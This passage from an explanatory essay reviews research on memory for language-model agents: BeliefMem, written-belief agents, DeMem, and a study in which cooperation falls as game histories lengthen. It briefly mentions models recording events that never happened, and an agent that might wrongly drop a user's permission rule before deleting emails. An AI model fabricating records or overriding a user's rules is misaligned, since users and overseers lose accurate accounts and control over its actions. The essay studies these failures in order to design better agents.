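A Bayesian asks how much more likely an observation is if a conclusion is true than if it is false. If a timeout is equally likely whether API X is overloaded or closed, the timeout favours neither explanation, but BeliefMem could raise both scores. A given level of support in BeliefMem also doesn't correspond to a fixed strength of evidence. Support of 0.5 raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7. To make the same change, a Bayesian would have to think the observation 3.5 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if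 it is false. The same support raises a score from 0.9 to 0.95, which requires a ratio of only about 2.1.

When an observation supports a rival conclusion, BeliefMem cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, whatever it was before, so the order of the evidence matters. A conclusion that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.25 if it receives support of 0.5 and then a contradiction, but at 0.625 if the contradiction comes first. Conditionalization would give the same answer in either order if both observations concerned the same unchanging fact. The cut makes more sense for things that change, such as whether a service is working, because the latest observation often matters most.

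### What BeliefMem gained

The researchers tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that span up to 35 sessions. Using GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.4 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Mem0, the best of the other systems, scored 35.2 in the researchers' run, but its developers had published a score of 41.0.

They also tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home described in text. Each memory system could draw on records of 3,000 earlier attempts. BeliefMem completed 58.7% of the tasks. ReadAgent, which stores short gists of what it reads, completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%. BeliefMem completed 13 more of the 274 tasks than ReadAgent, but its lead came entirely from homes like those in its records. In unfamiliar homes it completed one task fewer. It did slightly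 better overall with 1,500 records (59.9%) but worse with 2,000 (53.3%), so its results seem to depend a good deal on which records it has.

Removing parts of the system helps to show what mattered:

| What the agent could see | LoCoMo score | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely conclusion | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| All the conclusions, without scores | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| All the conclusions, with scores | 42.4 | 59.9% |

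Most of the benefit in the household tasks came from keeping the alternatives at all, while the scores mattered more in the conversations. The top row doesn't fairly represent single-conclusion memory in general, though, since Mem0 also stores single conclusions and did considerably better on both tests.

BeliefMem can also recover from bad memories. The researchers planted false conclusions in 102 cases, then gave the system ten observations in each, some valid and some misleading. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a system that stored one conclusion at a time. However, the researchers supplied these observations, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would decide to look for evidence itself. An agent that believes API X has closed, for example, has to call the API again before it can see any evidence that it's still open.

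### Acting only from a written belief

Lidayan and colleagues have the agent write its beliefs in ordinary sentences. At each step, the agent reads its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. It then chooses its next action using only the task instructions and the new belief. In Wordle, where a player has six guesses at a five-letter word, the belief might be that the word starts with G and contains no E.

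The researchers tried this with three large models, without special training, on five games and tasks. Compared with the same models reading the full history, success fell by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Often the model had left something important out of its belief or updated the belief wrongly. For example, one falsely assumed that a secret code couldn't repeat a character. Models also sometimes recorded events that had never happened.

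An error in one belief carries over to the next. A model with the full history can still work out the correct belief, but a model with only its latest belief has to wait for an observation that contradicts the error, and by then it may have too few guesses left.

By the twentieth step, DeepSeek V3's beliefs were on average about a fifth as long as the full history, and Gemini's were about half as long. But in Twenty Questions, Gemini copied every answer word for word, so its beliefs were longer than the history they replaced, and it did little better than R1.

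Training reduced the errors. In a code-breaking game, researchers rewarded a model with 7 billion weights whenever its belief listed exactly the characters still possible at each position. After this training, the model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 without the reward and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. The reward requires a program that can calculate the correct belief and check the model's belief against it, which is possible for few real tasks.

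For a programming task, the researchers used a more general reward, based on how well the model could reconstruct its latest observation from its new belief. The trained model passed 47.9% of tests, compared with 45.5% without the reward and 51.9% for a model with the full history, which used more than twice as much memory. With a penalty for long beliefs instead of this reward, ABBEL answered 40% more questions correctly than MEM1 on the 16-question test described earlier and used a third less memory. None of the tests lasted more than 20 steps, so they don't show how quickly errors would build up over a day's work.

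### Remembering only what changes the decision

A reward for reconstructing observations encourages an agent to describe the past accurately. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) argues that memory should instead distinguish two histories only if the agent should act differently after them. Piccione and Rubinstein's officer remembers this way. The officer can't describe the enemy's position but can still tell the artillery whether to fire.

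The theory gives an agent a fixed number of memory slots. When a question or choice comes up, the agent can consult only one slot, so it must act the same way after any two histories that share it. The loss from an action after a given history is how much worse it does than the best action for that history. A group of histories can share a slot within a given loss tolerance if and only if a single action keeps the loss within that tolerance for all of them.

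Suppose the agent can try API X (action A) or use API Y (action B), and its tolerance is 0.1:

| What happened | Loss from A | Loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| API X was briefly overloaded and has recovered | 0 | 0.6 |
| API X works, but API Y is slightly better today | 0.05 | 0 |
| API X has closed | 0.7 | 0 |

With one slot, the agent could lose 0.7 by always choosing A or 0.6 by always choosing B, so it needs at least two. It could group the first two histories and choose A for them, losing at most 0.05. Grouping the last two and choosing B is better, because it loses nothing. A summary that grouped histories by what they have in common would probably put the first two together, because API X works in both.

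Checking histories in pairs isn't enough. Suppose there are three histories and three actions, and each action is disastrous after a different one of the histories. Any two histories then have a safe action in common, but no action is safe after all three. Deciding whether a given number of slots is enough is NP-hard, like planning with imperfect recall. The researchers' system, DeMem, therefore starts with few slots and splits one when it finds strong evidence that two histories in it require different actions.

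### What the decision alone leaves out

DeMem's agent knows the question before it chooses a slot. Forgetting is much riskier for an agent that compacts its record, because it usually doesn't know what questions will come. It can safely merge two histories only if they call for the same action on every question that might arise. For example, whether Summer Yue told her agent to wait for permission doesn't affect what it should do while it is only reading her emails, but it matters a great deal once the agent can delete them.

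The theory also treats each choice as separate from later ones, so it leaves out another loss. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a bug is on line 42 after one history and 95% sure after another. It should check line 42 first in both cases, so the two histories could share a slot. If a test then gives a result four times as likely if the bug is somewhere else, the agent's confidence should drop to 27% in the first case, where it should probably look elsewhere, and to 83% in the second, where it should probably keep checking line 42. But it no longer knows which case it is in. Storing a belief state would have kept the two apart. Counting whole plans as actions could extend the theory to cover this, but the agent would then have more histories to keep apart.

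### How well DeMem works

DeMem, using GPT-4o-mini, answered 91.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly, as judged by two language models. The next best system, Mnemis, answered 88.8%. Each system's score varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the lead is narrow. These figures aren't comparable with BeliefMem's 42.4, which measures word overlap. DeMem also had small leads on a second conversation benchmark and on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones. It completed 24% of MemoryArena tasks, compared with an average of 20% for systems that search their past records.

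The researchers have better evidence for their complaint about descriptions. For 1,000 pairs of LoCoMo questions, they checked whether one short memory could support correct answers to both. The similarity of the conversations behind the questions predicted the result hardly better than chance. With the same amount of memory, DeMem gave the answering model 83% of the passages it needed, while searching by similarity gave it 66%.

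But DeMem decides when to split a slot by scoring possible answers against the benchmark's reference answers. The models that do this scoring are different from the ones that judge its final answers, but a deployed agent would have no reference answers to score against. When the researchers reversed 20% of this feedback at random, DeMem's score fell to 88.9%, about level with Mnemis. In a test with a smaller model, DeMem scored 49.0%, while two other systems that learn from feedback or from training scored 46.6% and 45.0%.

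DeMem also missed 37% of the real conflicts in conversations that the researchers had annotated. It ran out of slots in 31% of conversations, and it doesn't resolve any conflicts it finds after that.

### When a longer history does harm

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did worse when they could see more of the past. They tested seven openly available models on four games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player has an incentive not to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but both are better off if neither does. Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round would very probably be followed by another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80.

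Players that saw no history usually betrayed one another, and seeing a couple of rounds generally made them more cooperative. Beyond that, cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. The drop in cooperation lowered the players' rewards. In a game about trust, the reward for Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

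The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. An old betrayal stays in a long history and can prompt another, which then becomes part of the history. When an agent that saw two rounds played one that saw 80, the one with the longer history cooperated less.

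Written reasoning often made this worse. It did Llama-3.3-70B the most harm in the trust game. With 80 rounds of history, the model cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned before choosing and 100% when it chose without reasoning. Training Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits raised its cooperation in the same game from 35% to 100%. But 98% of those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

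Invented records restored cooperation by misleading the players, which would be dangerous against an opponent who intended to exploit them. The experiment supports changing how an agent uses its history more than it supports deleting that history. It covers only open models, several of them from 2024 or earlier. Size alone didn't keep the models cooperative, since the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated only 7.3% of the time in the trust game with 80 rounds of history.

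### Suggestions for designing notes

None of these studies tests a complete method for writing notes to a later agent, so the suggestions below are inferences from their results and from the philosophical arguments.

An agent should store its confidence and its sources with each important conclusion. For API X, it could write: "Three timeouts between 14:00 and 14:05. Probably overloaded (80%), possibly closed (20%). Not tried since." This note is longer than any of the four in the first table, but it is still short, and it lets the later agent judge whether to defer to the earlier one. If the later agent knows nothing more, it should adopt the percentages, adjusted for the time that has passed. But if it knows that the network was down, it can see that the percentages had no basis.

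An agent can't do this for everything. It could save long logs in a file and put only their location in the note. DeMem's criterion is useful for deciding what else to leave out, if the agent considers later choices as well as the next one. The agent should keep users' rules word for word, outside the summary, because a rule may not matter for hours and then determine whether an action is allowed.

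Notes should also record which evidence each conclusion is already based on. Anna would go from 16/17 to 64/65 if she counted Ben's report twice. An AI agent could easily make this mistake, because the same fact may appear in a summary, a notes file and a search of old records. Under BeliefMem's rule, reading one observation three times, with support of 0.5 each time, would raise a score from 0.4 to 0.925. BeliefMem records which parts of a conversation support each entry, so its software could check for repeats.

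Separate observations can also have a common cause. Three timeouts within five minutes may all result from one brief overload. If so, they are hardly better evidence that API X has closed than a single timeout. The agent's later self can take this into account if the agent records the times of the failures as well as their number.

Finally, a storage rule that developers fix before deployment may not be the one the agent would want in the middle of a task. Like the traveller before the coin toss, the developers choose one rule for every situation the agent might meet. BeliefMem may be an example. With a setting that strongly favoured recent memories, it completed 58.6% of tasks in familiar homes and 61.2% in unfamiliar ones. Without that preference, it completed 63.6% and 56.0%. Each difference is only seven tasks, and two settings that should have been equivalent gave results up to three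 points apart, so the pattern may be noise. If the pattern is real, developers who don't know where the agent will work have to compromise, while an agent that can tell whether a home is familiar could choose the better setting each time.

That is a reason to let agents add to their notes as they work, but not to let them decide everything the notes contain. An agent in the middle of a task knows more about it than its developers did, but it may have made a mistake that they would have caught. If it wrongly concludes that a user's rule no longer applies, it shouldn't be able to delete the only copy of that rule.
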